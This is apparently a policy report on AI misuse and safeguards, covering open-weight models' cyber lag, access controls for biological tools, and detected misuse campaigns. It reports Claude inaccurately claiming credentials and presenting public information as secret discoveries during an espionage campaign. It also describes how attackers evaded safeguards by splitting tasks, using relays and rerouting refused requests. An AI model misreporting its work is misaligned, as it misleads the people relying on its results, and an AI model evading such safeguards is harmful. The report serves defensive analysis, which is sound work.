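The shorter end of the estimate comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before its release, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before its own. The longer end comes from cyber ranges, including a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as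 Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the leading cyber models, so V4-Pro's lag on this range was longer than the headline figure.

AISI gives the ranges less weight because it used only a few. They also lacked active defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

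AISI warns against applying the estimate outside cybersecurity. An open-weight model could be four months behind at finding software flaws but much further behind, or not behind at all, in biology. Broader estimates measure other things. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months, and SecureBio's estimate was about four months.

The gap may also have changed since July. AISI cautioned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In the later joint test, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Forkast notes that these findings are preliminary and have wide margins of error.

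A low price can partly make up for lower ability. AISI calculated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. This helps if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always fails at the same step.

### What the lag means for hosted safeguards

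The lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears limits how long a hosted model's safeguards can keep an ability away from attackers. In a hypothetical example, a new cyber ability would lead to ten successful attacks a month without safeguards, or 240 over two years. The only developer whose model has the ability prevents 90% of these attacks for five months, until an equally capable open-weight model appears and the attackers switch to it.

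| | Attacks in first 5 months | Attacks in next 19 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| Safeguards on the hosted model | 5 | 190 | 195 |
| Safeguards, and defenders fix half the vulnerable systems within 5 months | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The safeguards prevent 45 attacks, or 19% of the total. With a ten-month lag, they would prevent 90. The repairs prevent another 95, so most of the benefit comes from what defenders do before the open-weight model is released. AISI likewise describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

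Safeguards on hosted models are still worth having, because each new leading model may have abilities that no open-weight model can match yet. But they mostly delay misuse of a given ability rather than prevent it.

### Biological design tools

Downloadable biological design tools, like downloadable chatbots, could contribute to serious harm. These tools are AI systems that learn from biological data, such as protein structures and genetic sequences, to make predictions or propose designs. Scientists use them to develop drugs, vaccines and crops. A tool that predicts how an emerging virus will behave could help a vaccine team, but someone could also misuse it to make a virus more dangerous.

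Rules for chatbots fit these tools badly. A person who asks a chatbot for help usually describes the task in words, which may reveal a harmful aim. A biological tool may receive only a sequence or a structure and return another one. The user doesn't have to explain why, and it can be difficult to tell whether the output is dangerous. In its taxonomy of safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum found that several common protections for language models existed only in theory for biological tools:

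| Safeguard | Language models | Biological tools |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model can do, especially by filtering data | Common | Increasingly common |
| Training the model to refuse | Common | Only theorised |
| Automatic detection of misuse | Common | Only theorised |
| Controlling access | Widely used | Widely used |

Tests of how much a chatbot helps novices can miss these tools too. Many of the tools are so hard to operate that a novice would get little from them alone, though an expert might get a great deal. Many of their developers are academic groups that, unlike the companies that publish frontier safety frameworks, lack the money or staff to run an access programme.

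### Leaving out viral data

Two developers have tried to limit their models' dangerous abilities by leaving data about viruses out of training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, did poorly on certain predictions about viruses that infect humans after its developers excluded a broad group of viruses that includes them.

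Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 and restored part of the missing ability. Data exclusion therefore makes misuse harder, but it isn't a permanent barrier once people can download the model. It also deprives vaccine researchers of the same abilities.

OpenAI roughly halved the biology-related training data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. One possible reason is that gpt-oss still had half the data, while Evo 2's developers removed a whole category. A general language model may also learn the same facts from many sources. The two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways that hid any effect of filtering, so the comparison doesn't establish how well filtering works for chatbots.

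### NTI's framework for managed access

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose matching access to a tool's risk. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework has four risk levels and sets easier conditions for people who use a tool through an API than for those who download it:

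| Risk level | Example | Who can download everything | Who can use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: Low | A broad model of biological sequences that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: Medium | Designs variants of one virus common in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
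| 4: High | Learned from dangerous pathogens, with new experimental data to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason |

The conditions for API access are easier to meet because the host can watch for unusual use and keep the tool's safeguards in place. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version through an API, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

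Developers first ask how far someone could misuse the tool. They then consider whether it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything known in nature, or works across many organisms, any of which can justify a higher level. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts, but many developers can't get one, so developers will often set the level themselves. A lower level saves them work and brings them more users.

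The checks on users become stricter at each step. The developer first confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group, to establish that the user is identifiable and legitimate. If access requires a reason, the user must also pass a stronger identity check, such as a video call, and show a connection to the scientific community, perhaps through publications. If access is for a specific project, the developer checks the plans against funding documents or contacts a colleague of the user. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA manufacturers often make before filling a high-risk order.

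Such checks can favour famous universities over newer or poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest flexibility about what evidence is accepted. One of their interviewees wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated system. The two also argue that an API can widen access, because many scientists lack the computers or technical skill to run a downloaded tool.

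The servers, legal agreements and staff cost money, and Carter and Butchello want funders to support shared platforms so that each laboratory doesn't have to build its own. Another obstacle is that most journals and many funders require researchers to share their data and tools openly. A platform could give reviewers full access to check a result without publishing the weights, but journals would have to accept this arrangement.

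The framework is a proposal, and its effect on misuse is unknown. It can do little about tools that people have already downloaded. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid users from sharing the tool, but one careless or dishonest user could still leak it, as with verified downloads of language models.

### Controlling the data

If people can restore a model's missing ability with the right data, access to that data matters as well as access to the model. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The higher levels cover data about viruses, ranked by how much the data could help a model learn dangerous properties. Level 4 is for data that could teach a model how viruses that can cause human pandemics might become more harmful than known versions.

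Controls would be stricter at higher levels, from managed access at level 1 to verified identity, approval of each use and prior screening. For levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they bring their code to the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers already use such environments. For models trained on highly hazardous data, the weights would also stay inside the environment. Nobody has shown that this works for very large training runs, which need much more computing power.

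The restrictions would apply only to new data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would classify their data before collecting them. Local or regional committees would review these classifications by a fixed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. Scientists could appeal. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, unlike many earlier American research rules, which apply only to institutions with government grants. During a major outbreak, the government would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

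The case for this approach is strongest if dangerous abilities require new laboratory data, which are expensive and take expertise to produce. An attacker who downloaded an open model would then still lack the data to restore its missing abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that new data might not be necessary. Some models already predict how well viruses will survive and spread from genetic sequences alone, and large collections of these are public. If models can learn dangerous abilities from those collections, controls on new data would come too late, and the levels would need revision. The rules would also need to apply in every country with major biological laboratories, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere.

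### When agents connect the tools

The controls on tools and data are based on the assumptions that people find the tools hard to use and that reviewers can judge each one separately. AI agents weaken both assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, describes how an agent can choose a suitable tool, prepare its input, interpret the result and pass it to the next tool. Early evaluations suggest that agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating tools.

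An agent that helps people use specialist tools can have a large effect even if the tools themselves don't change. Suppose a harmless research project needs three such tools, and a student has a 20% chance of using each one correctly. If the steps are independent, the student completes the whole sequence 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). With an agent that raises each chance to 70%, the student completes it about 34% of the time, or roughly 43 times as often. A reviewer who tested each tool separately would find no change and miss the new pathway.

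The Forum distinguishes this effect, which lets more people use existing abilities, from an increase in what experts can do. An agent might help an expert combine tools to produce designs that would be impractical to find by hand. It might also recreate a restricted tool from published papers and open software, which would weaken NTI's framework even if every verified user behaved well. The Forum calls these concerns preliminary and doesn't estimate how likely they are. A design made on a computer also has to work in a laboratory, where the novices in the 2025 trial struggled.

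Tool developers can't deal with misuse alone. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that barriers built into biological tools did not stop current AI agents.

The Forum recommends spreading safeguards across the model, the software that runs the agent, the tools and the services they connect to. For riskier work, these could include extra authorisation, logs and human review. Agents also need different monitoring from chatbots. An agent may respond to one ordinary request by making dozens of tool calls, running code and retrieving data, so the warning signs may appear only in the sequence of actions. The company hosting the agent may be able to see that sequence, while the host of each tool sees only its own part.

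If someone runs an open-weight agent with downloaded tools, no company sees the activity. The Forum therefore also recommends controls outside AI, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order. Screening can stop a dangerous order regardless of which model or tool produced the design, but the companies have to keep updating their methods as design tools improve.

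## What detected misuse shows about missed pathways

Developers design safeguards for the misuse they expect. When they catch someone misusing a model, they can compare the case with those expectations and look for gaps.

### From a signal to a change

This feedback loop has five stages: the developer receives a signal of misuse, investigates it, reconstructs the pathway, compares the pathway with the threat model, and makes a change. Suppose a bank tells a developer that criminals are sending its customers convincing fake messages. The developer's investigators find an account that produced matching text. They then work out how the fraud group got access, what it used the model for, and what it did without AI. They find that the group bought access from a reseller and used the model to reply to victims as well as to write the original messages.

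The investigators can then find the fault by asking these questions in order:

| Question | If the answer is no | Likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Was the pathway on the developer's list? | Nobody had thought of it | Add it to the threat model and look for similar ones |
| Did it have a safeguard? | The developer knew of the danger but left it open | Build a safeguard or restrict access |
| Did the safeguard cover this access route? | It worked only elsewhere | Extend it |
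| Did the safeguard recognise the misuse? | It was too weak | Improve it and test it again |
| Did anyone act on the warning? | Each company left it to another | Decide who is responsible |

After making a change, the developer should test it on variations of the case as well as the original, because a classifier that has only learned to recognise this group's messages will miss messages from the next group.

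How quickly the developer notices and investigates misuse also matters. If the group defrauds four people a day, and the developer takes 20 days to notice and five to investigate, 100 people lose money. Halving the time to notice would spare 40 of them, while halving the time to investigate would spare only 10.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group built a system around Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to run several copies of Claude at once. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

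| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Gave general directions |
| Breaking in | Found flaws and prepared attacks | Approved the attacks |
| Spreading through a network | Worked out what stolen credentials could open | Approved access to sensitive systems |
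| Collecting data | Extracted data and sorted them by value | Approved what to take |
| Handover | Kept detailed records | Probably passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic had foreseen much of this misuse, but it was surprised by how quickly attackers began using AI's cyber capabilities on a large scale. The company says its evaluations had shown these capabilities doubling in six months, and that it was already tracking attackers' use of AI. In an earlier case, from June 2025, people had still directed the operation closely.

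The safeguards that judge one request at a time didn't stop the campaign, because the operators hid their purpose and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity continued for so long. By then the group had broken into a handful of organisations. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. The investigation took another ten days, during which the company closed accounts as it found them.

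Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its results. Nobody had designed this delay as a safeguard, and more reliable models could remove it.

After the investigation, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also began developing new ways to investigate large, distributed operations. These changes address the weakness the case exposed, but the company didn't publish a test showing how much sooner it would catch a similar campaign.

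### The operation against about 50 organisations

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations. Its Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, but these students weren't novices. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive cyber job at another.

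The group ran several projects in parallel. Some AI agents looked for exposed systems, while others searched security products for unknown flaws or helped develop malware. A lead agent divided work among the others, and they used saved records to continue projects in later sessions. Another 13 agents collected public military and government material on a schedule, even when nobody was operating them.

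The group took students' personal data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. In one of its research projects, it found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

Anthropic had warned in November 2025 that GTG-1002's techniques would spread, so it had foreseen the general method GTG-10007 used. But it stopped GTG-10007 only after the group had stolen data and produced working exploits. The company doesn't say what first alerted it or how long the operation had been running.

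Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but it doesn't describe changing the model or the threat model in response to this case. Even after the ban, the group can keep using an exploit without Claude. For this pathway, a safeguard has to work during the research stage to prevent much of the later harm.

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised AI agents rather than by their technical skill. A threat model that ranked attackers only by expertise would have missed this difference. In response, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended its probes to cover the behaviour it had found.

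### Biology cases that exposed a wrong assumption

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. Anthropic found only related exchanges that had also been blocked, but it kept investigating because the application named a military research institute. It discovered a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, and its developers set up another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

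The investigation found a reseller, a gap in data retention and misuse that had moved to another model. Counting only blocked requests would have missed these problems and suggested success. Anthropic closed the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data.

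In two other cases, the classifiers worked as designed but allowed most of the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and these users were researchers studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably detect a user's intention in such work, and that advanced biological capabilities should be available only through programmes for trusted users.

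These cases showed that the threat model made wrong assumptions about who would misuse the model and for what. They don't show that anyone was trying to build a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and the work also had legitimate uses.

### What the companies' reports count

Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September report because they were especially notable or new, not because they were typical. The report covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks and fraud to weapons and distillation. It measures each case differently, for example by the number of organisations attacked, accounts used or messages exchanged. The 832 banned accounts are a broader sample, but they include only cyber misuse that Anthropic caught.

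OpenAI usually counts networks or groups of accounts, and several of its recent reports focus on a single theme. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists mainly scams and influence operations. A type of misuse can be absent from such a report because it didn't occur, or because the company didn't find it or left it out.

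The totals of disrupted networks don't show whether misuse is increasing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) said the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* gave the same figure after a case in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen news outlets over roughly 15 months, so a pathway can stay in use for a long time even when its results are public.

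Both companies mainly see how their own models are used. In the August case, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote their fake institute, but the institute's articles came from elsewhere. OpenAI sampled 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from real academics. Anthropic often sees operators preparing an influence operation, but needs outside evidence to learn what happens after publication. It can see even less when people use its models through another company's cloud, as with Fable conversations on Bedrock.

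According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker of threats from adversarial distillation in 2026. Google also owns Mandiant, a security company that investigates computer break-ins for victims. This gives Google a second source of evidence, because a victim's computers may hold traces of an attack that used another developer's model or a downloaded one.

### Why detected cases are a biased sample

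An invented example shows how misleading the detected cases can be. Suppose there are 1,000 misuse campaigns in a year:

| Access route | Campaigns | Chance of detection | Detected campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored accounts | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Relays | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Downloaded models | 300 | 0% | 0 |

Half the campaigns run through monitored accounts, but these make up 91% of the detected ones. If analysts knew the detection rate for each pathway, they could correct for this by dividing the number of detected campaigns by that rate. For relays, 10 ÷ 0.05 gives the true total of 200. The method fails for downloaded models because no campaigns are detected. Someone who runs a model on a private computer leaves no logs with the developer, so analysts need evidence from victims, police or seized computers.

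In practice, nobody knows the detection rates for the other routes either. If the developer doubled its detection rate for monitored accounts to 40%, detected campaigns would rise from 110 to 210 even though misuse hadn't increased.

Detected cases also overrepresent careless or unsuccessful actors. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful aim are often less sophisticated, since skilled actors can make their requests look harmless. One criminal in its report accidentally exposed the address of his own server. Most of the influence operations it found reached few real people, partly because the company stopped some of them early. One exception is the Russian operation in OpenAI's October report, which OpenAI gave the second-highest rating for impact because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result.

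Some harms are easier to notice than others. An extortion victim receives a demand for money, but a company may never learn that a spy has copied its research. Even large frauds can be hard to detect from individual conversations. Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed how the business made money by deceiving its users.

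Stolen credentials can make investigators blame the wrong person. One activist spent a month attacking European political organisations using only other customers' API keys, and mixed his requests with theirs. A developer that checked only the account names would have attributed the misuse to legitimate businesses.

The bias makes it hard to interpret one of the report's most reassuring findings, that only one of the cases Anthropic published, a distillation case, involved misuse of Fable or Mythos models. Their safeguards may have worked, but Fable had been public for less than three months of the period covered, and skilled users may have escaped detection. There is also some evidence that misuse shifted to less protected models. A researcher working on bird flu used only older, weaker models, where the strictest biology classifiers didn't apply, and the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying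 to copy Fable's cyber skills and turned to models it considered less well guarded.

### NIST's findings on monitoring after release

Better monitoring could reduce some of this bias. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) examined the obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), a report for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society.

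Several of the problems they found could hide a misuse pathway:

- Companies keep records in separate systems, which makes it hard to trace one activity through all of them.
- Many organisations don't check whether people who adapt a model are breaking its terms of use.
- Open-weight models often have no central organisation that can monitor their use.
- There is no central body for reporting incidents, and people disagree about what counts as one.
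- Companies may keep useful information secret to avoid legal trouble, protect customers' privacy or preserve a commercial advantage.

Workshop participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. This adds to the bias towards visible harm, because journalists can't report a theft that nobody noticed. Participants couldn't agree on who should monitor AI systems or who should fix the problems that are found, so a cloud company might detect suspicious activity without knowing whether the developer, the customer or the police should act on it.

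Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published research but didn't measure how often each problem occurs. The number of comments about a subject also partly reflects who attended, and their literature review stopped in June 2025, before Anthropic detected GTG-1002. Still, the later cases fit many of their findings, especially that misuse is hard to follow across several companies.

NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, presents the document as a guide to problems that need more research. It isn't a standard for developers to follow. Rao and colleagues do recommend using monitoring to compare what happens after release with earlier test results, which would strengthen the feedback loop. If a model passed its tests but criminals later found it useful, the developer could look for the step or type of user that the tests left out.

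### Finding a pathway before anyone misuses it

Developers can search their records for misuse without waiting for an alert. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Such a search can reveal a pathway that no classifier was built to detect. It will miss users whose institutions the investigators don't recognise, and it can't cover conversations that nobody kept, though Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would narrow that gap.

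Bounty programmes pay outsiders for finding faults. They suit well-defined questions, such as whether anyone can get past a particular classifier, because the developer can check the answer and decide how much to pay. They are less suited to finding new pathways. If a programme covers only jailbreaks, a researcher who discovers that a reseller never checks its customers may not qualify for a reward. A developer could broaden the rules to pay for evidence of any unguarded pathway, provided researchers demonstrate it with harmless material.

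Bounties can also go to dishonest people. According to Anthropic, one criminal said he had collected software bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Companies therefore need to fix a reported flaw and investigate whether anyone has already used it.

Outside red teams can run the same tests on several companies. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, for example, identified specific weaknesses for two of four leading developers to correct. To look for missed pathways, a red team would also need permission to try different access routes, including older models and resellers. It could pursue a harmless goal that resembles a dangerous one and record how long each company takes to notice.

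Giving outside testers early access to a model creates a risk that attackers will reach it through the testers' systems. Anthropic describes a criminal group that broke into an AI vendor's evaluation system and stole its API keys. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It never reached one, but a developer should include its testers' systems in the threat model before giving the testers early access.

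A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account that was producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic. The misuse had already started, but sharing such findings can still warn other companies before the same actors turn to their services.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that an actor may use different models for different parts of an operation. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps because the operators were using those companies' models too. Lists of accounts and internet addresses soon go out of date, but a description of the whole pathway stays useful for longer because another company can use it to check its own access routes.

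## How gap analysis ranks safeguards

A developer that searches carefully for gaps will probably find more than it can close at once. Gap analysis helps it decide where to start. The developer compares its list of misuse pathways with its safeguards to find where protection is missing or weak, then estimates how much harm each improvement would prevent.

### The coverage table

A coverage table has a row for each pathway and a column for each safeguard. Each cell records, in this order, whether the safeguard exists, whether it applies to that pathway, how it performed in tests there, and who is responsible for it.

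The table below is a hypothetical example for a developer worried about criminals using its model to break into company networks. Each row covers the same harm through a different access route.

| Route | Data filtering | Refusal training | Classifier monitoring | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | No | Yes; yes; passed; training team | Yes; yes; passed; monitoring team | Yes; yes; untested; accounts team |
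| Reseller | No | Yes; yes; passed; training team | Yes; partly; weak; monitoring team | Yes; no; no test; nobody |
| Fine-tuning service | No | Yes; partly; weak; nobody | Yes; yes; untested; monitoring team | Yes; yes; passed; accounts team |

An empty cell can be deliberate or an oversight. This developer doesn't filter security knowledge out of its training data, perhaps because engineers need the same knowledge to defend networks. It should record its reason so that later reviewers know the omission was deliberate.

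The empty cell for access control on the reseller route is different, because better checks on direct customers wouldn't fill it. The developer has to extend access control to this route, perhaps through its contracts with authorised resellers, or find another safeguard that works there.

The developer at least has a measurement for a weak cell. It knows that its classifiers block some dangerous requests from relays but can't link one user's requests to each other, so it can estimate how much an improvement would add.

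An untested safeguard might stop nearly every attack or hardly any. The developer shouldn't count it as protection, but should usually test it before paying for a replacement.

Test results don't always carry over from one row to another. Refusals that pass a direct test should also work through a relay that uses the genuine model, but the developer has to test them again after fine-tuning. The developer should also date each result, because some services' refusal rates changed considerably within three months in SecureBio's tests.

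Nobody is responsible for refusals after fine-tuning, so that cell will probably stay weak until someone takes charge of it.

Counting the filled cells is a poor way to judge a row, since one strong safeguard can stop more attacks than three weak ones.

### What developers do in each column

The columns come from GovAI's August survey, which sorts its five practices into three levels: the model (data filtering and refusal training), deployment (monitoring and access control) and governance (evaluation before release). Evaluation doesn't stop anyone by itself, so it has no column of its own, but it supplies the test results in the cells.

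Developers apply these practices unevenly, and the evidence for them varies too:

| Practice | How evenly developers apply it | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Some do it, for biological tools and language models | Two biological tools did worse on virus tasks; gpt-oss showed no clear effect | Further training can restore the knowledge |
| Refusal training | Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100% across 52 models | GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hostile cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning |
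| Monitoring | Data retention differs by model, platform and customer | Anthropic caught several large operations, some after they had stolen data | Works only where somebody runs it |
| Access control | Developers accept different customers | Mainly companies' accounts of their own programmes | Stolen accounts and resale |
| Evaluation | Few developers have described tests of maliciously trained open-weight models | Can reveal a danger but can't prove safety | Depends on which attacker the developer imagines |

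The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) how developers use keyword lists and automated classifiers to remove dangerous documents from training data. It gives two reasons not to rely on filtering alone: vaccine researchers and network defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and a model may work out something dangerous by combining harmless facts. Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

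The Forum also described using distillation to make specialised models, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but contains little information about weapons. Developers would have to pay for a separate model for each use, and it was unclear whether attackers could rebuild the missing abilities.

A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was more optimistic, citing new research in which changes to training data produced strong safeguards. But the experiments are still expensive, slow and prone to error. A developer can replace a faulty classifier while a model is in use, whereas correcting a mistake in filtering the training data may require retraining the model.

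The Forum also includes a type of safeguard that isn't among GovAI's five practices: helping governments and other organisations defend society, for example by sharing information and early warnings. The table therefore needs another column for safeguards that the AI developer doesn't run, such as a bank's payment checks or a DNA manufacturer's screening.

### A formula for ranking improvements

The table shows where protection is missing but not how much each gap matters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of residual risk. A simple formula for one pathway is:

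Residual risk = attempts × chance of success × share not blocked × harm

Attempts are the campaigns people start on a route in a year. The chance of success is the chance that a campaign causes harm if no AI safeguard blocks it. Analysts can estimate this chance by multiplying the chances that each step of the campaign succeeds.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* provides a precedent for this kind of calculation. It uses past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of similar events to convert test results into the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. One of its inputs is a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a complex pathogen.

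Analysts have to use the same unit throughout, either attempts or attackers. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries. If the tries were independent, the safeguards stopped about 93% of single tries but only 50% of attackers. An analyst who applied the 93% figure to a count of attackers would underestimate the residual risk by a factor of seven.

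In an invented case with three routes, every successful attack does the same harm, so residual risk is the expected number of successful attacks a year.

| Route | Attempts | Chance of success | Share blocked | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 100 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Resellers | 40 | 0.10 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 0.20 | 40% | 1.2 |

Direct access has the most attempts but the lowest residual risk, because its safeguards are the strongest. Suppose the developer can afford one of three improvements:

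- Blocking 95% of direct attempts would prevent 0.5 successful attacks a year.
- Blocking 75% of reseller attempts would prevent 1.0.
- Blocking 70% of fine-tuning attempts would prevent 0.6.

The reseller improvement looks best, provided that blocked attackers give up.

### When blocked attackers go elsewhere

Now suppose half of the newly blocked attackers try another route. Those from direct access and resellers move to fine-tuning, while those from fine-tuning move to resellers. Each moves only once and has the same chance of success as anyone else on the new route.

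| Improvement | Newly blocked attempts | Attempts that move | Successful attacks they add | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access, 90% to 95% | 5 | 2.5 to fine-tuning | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Resellers, 50% to 75% | 10 | 5 to fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning, 40% to 70% | 3 | 1.5 to resellers | 0.075 | 0.525 |

Accounting for displacement changes the top priority from reseller safeguards to fine-tuning safeguards. An attacker who gets through on the reseller route has a 10% chance of success. One who is blocked there and turns to fine-tuning has a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6), because the altered model is more useful and the safeguards are weak. Blocking that attacker therefore slightly increases the risk of misuse.

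The reseller improvement is still the best choice if fewer than about 38% of newly blocked attackers switch to another pathway. If more than 83% switch, it increases the total number of successful attacks.

The order of the improvements matters too. On its own, the reseller improvement saves 0.4. If the developer has already strengthened fine-tuning, the reseller improvement saves about 0.74, because attackers who move from fine-tuning to the reseller face better safeguards. Doing both saves about 1.26, more than the sum of their separate savings.

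Attackers might also leave the developer's services. Suppose everyone who moves uses a free downloadable model, where they have a 5% chance of success and nothing blocks them. The net savings become 0.375 for direct access, 0.75 for resellers and 0.525 for fine-tuning, so resellers rank first again. The developer therefore has to estimate where attackers will go as well as how many will move. Anthropic's case reports include examples of misuse that moved to less protected models, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

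### Cost, honest users and uncertainty

The best improvement may not be the best use of a limited budget. Suppose the three improvements have these yearly costs and side effects, with half of the newly blocked attackers moving between the developer's own routes as before:

| Improvement | Net saving | Cost | Saving per $1 million | Honest customers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 0.2 | $250,000 | 0.8 | 4,000 |
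| Resellers | 0.4 | $1 million | 0.4 | 300 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.525 | $750,000 | 0.7 | 60 |

Direct access now ranks first because it costs so little, but it also blocks far more honest customers. If each wrongly blocked customer counts as a $100 loss, the full cost of the direct-access improvement rises to $650,000 and its saving per $1 million falls to 0.31, the lowest of the three. The figure for fine-tuning barely changes, at 0.69. Direct access ranks above fine-tuning only if the loss per blocked customer is less than about $9.

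Assigning the same dollar value to the harm done to each customer hides how much that harm varies. SecureBio points out that overly frequent refusals can affect clinicians, frustrate students and hinder useful research. A hospital that loses access during an emergency may suffer much more than $100 of harm, while someone who has to rephrase a question may lose only a minute. Developers should therefore record who they are blocking as well as how many.

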